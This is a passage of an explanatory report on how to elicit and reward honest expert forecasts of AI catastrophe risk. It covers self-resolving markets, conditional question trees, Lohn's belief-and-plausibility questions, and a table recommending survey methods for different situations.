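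The theory also assumes that experts' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. With enough such evidence, the final forecaster would be almost certain whether a catastrophe was coming. That may be reasonable for a question whose answer already exists but is hidden, such as whether a drug works. But whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 may depend on decisions that nobody will make until 2060, and no panel can have evidence of those today.

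Conflicts of interest make matters worse. If a developer's fee depended on the final forecast, the last few people to answer would have the most influence on that forecast and no financial reason to be honest.

The experiments tested simpler versions of the idea. Lehmann describes a 2020 study by Ahlstrom-Vij in which people used play money to trade on the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that paid out at their closing price were as accurate as ordinary prediction markets. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed that the payout rules differed. In an experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

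### Forecasts that experts can be held to sooner

Another approach is to ask experts whether certain events will happen within a few years, and to pay them using a proper scoring rule. However, it is hard to find near-term events that help predict what will happen by 2100.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of extinction if it did or did not happen.

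An event is informative only if it is reasonably likely as well as alarming. In a hypothetical example, an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. One event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise this estimate to 23%, while its absence would lower it to 3%. Learning whether it happens would move the estimate by 3.6 percentage points on average. A second event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, so learning whether it happens would move the estimate by just 0.09 points on average.

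The questions from the interviews that would have answers by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One of the best asked whether AI systems would deprive people of basic rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. But even that question had only 3.55% of the maximum possible value of information, so knowing the answer would settle little. Only eight people rated the questions, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the process takes a lot of work.

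The incentives also cover only part of the estimate. In the 10% example, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 10% × 23% plus 90% × 3%, or 5%, but the scoring rule checks only the 10%. An expert who reports that number honestly but says 2.3% instead of 23% would lower the estimate to 2.9% without penalty.

Skill at short-term questions also does not show whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament to have known answers. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so giving more weight to the accurate participants would not clearly raise or lower the combined estimate. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely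 events that did not happen. A survey full of such questions could reward people for habitually predicting that little will happen. Questions with answers due in 2030 should be a better test.

### Asking about evidence instead of probability

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides how little experts know. Imagine a die on which you can see only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, which gives what Lohn calls a Plausibility of 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

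Besides the probability of an AI catastrophe, Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Whatever remains is ignorance. One expert might say 25% because the evidence is 25% for and 75% against, with nothing unknown. Another might say 25% because the evidence is 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with 99.6% unknown. A government might respond to the first expert by imposing rules and to the second by funding research.

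The questions are easy to understand and fit any of the payment methods, but Lohn offers no way to reward honest answers to them. Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the remaining probability to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both figures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. For a loss of $1 trillion, the last pair would correspond to a fee between $30 billion and $320 billion.

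These rules treat every expert as an independent source of evidence, which produces absurd results in a large panel. If 100 experts each assigned 5% to catastrophe and the rest to "don't know", their combined Belief in catastrophe would be 99.4%. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends a different rule that is closer to averaging, which is the only sensible choice here. Lohn acknowledges that the new figures may be no more accurate than probabilities. Their main use is to show whether experts disagree about the evidence or about how much is unknown.

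### Which method suits which survey

| Situation | Method to try | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 experts, a new question and no strong conflicts | Truth serum | Give a random half of the panel a flat fee for comparison |
| Only 10 to 30 qualified experts | Peer betting on one threshold, or plain questioning with written reasons | Choose the announced share carefully |
| An earlier survey exists, but opinion may have shifted | Peer betting, with the earlier result as the announced share | Check that experts accept that share as a fair guess |
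| Experts already know one another's views precisely | Plain questioning | Use a different form in part of the sample to test for careless answers |
| Opposed camps with different starting views | Plain questioning, reported by camp, plus questions that 2030 will settle | Don't tell respondents that honesty earns the most |
| Respondents gain or lose large sums from the result | Plain questioning of independent experts, with disclosure of interests | No payment rule here can outweigh a large fee |
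| A fee requires a single number | Exact percentages, collected by plain questioning or after the truth serum's ranges | Avoid rewarding closeness to the consensus |
| The decision depends on what is unknown | Plain questioning with Lohn's two extra questions | Do not combine experts as if they were independent |

These suggestions rest mostly on theory. None of the experiments above compared the truth serum, peer betting and plain questioning on the same group of experts. The marble experiment measured effort when nobody had an outside reason to lie, and the experiments on lying mostly required no effort. A survey about AI catastrophe has to encourage both effort and honesty. Reciprocal scoring still needs a test in which neither group's pay depends on real outcomes.

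There are too few AI experts to settle these questions with experiments on them alone. An experiment would need about 430 people in each group to reliably detect an improvement as small as the one Karger and colleagues found, which is more than the Forecasting Research Institute's whole panel. Researchers could first compare the methods on larger professional groups, such as doctors or engineers, using questions whose answers the researchers know but the respondents do not. They could then give some respondents a reason to lie and see which payment rule keeps them honest.
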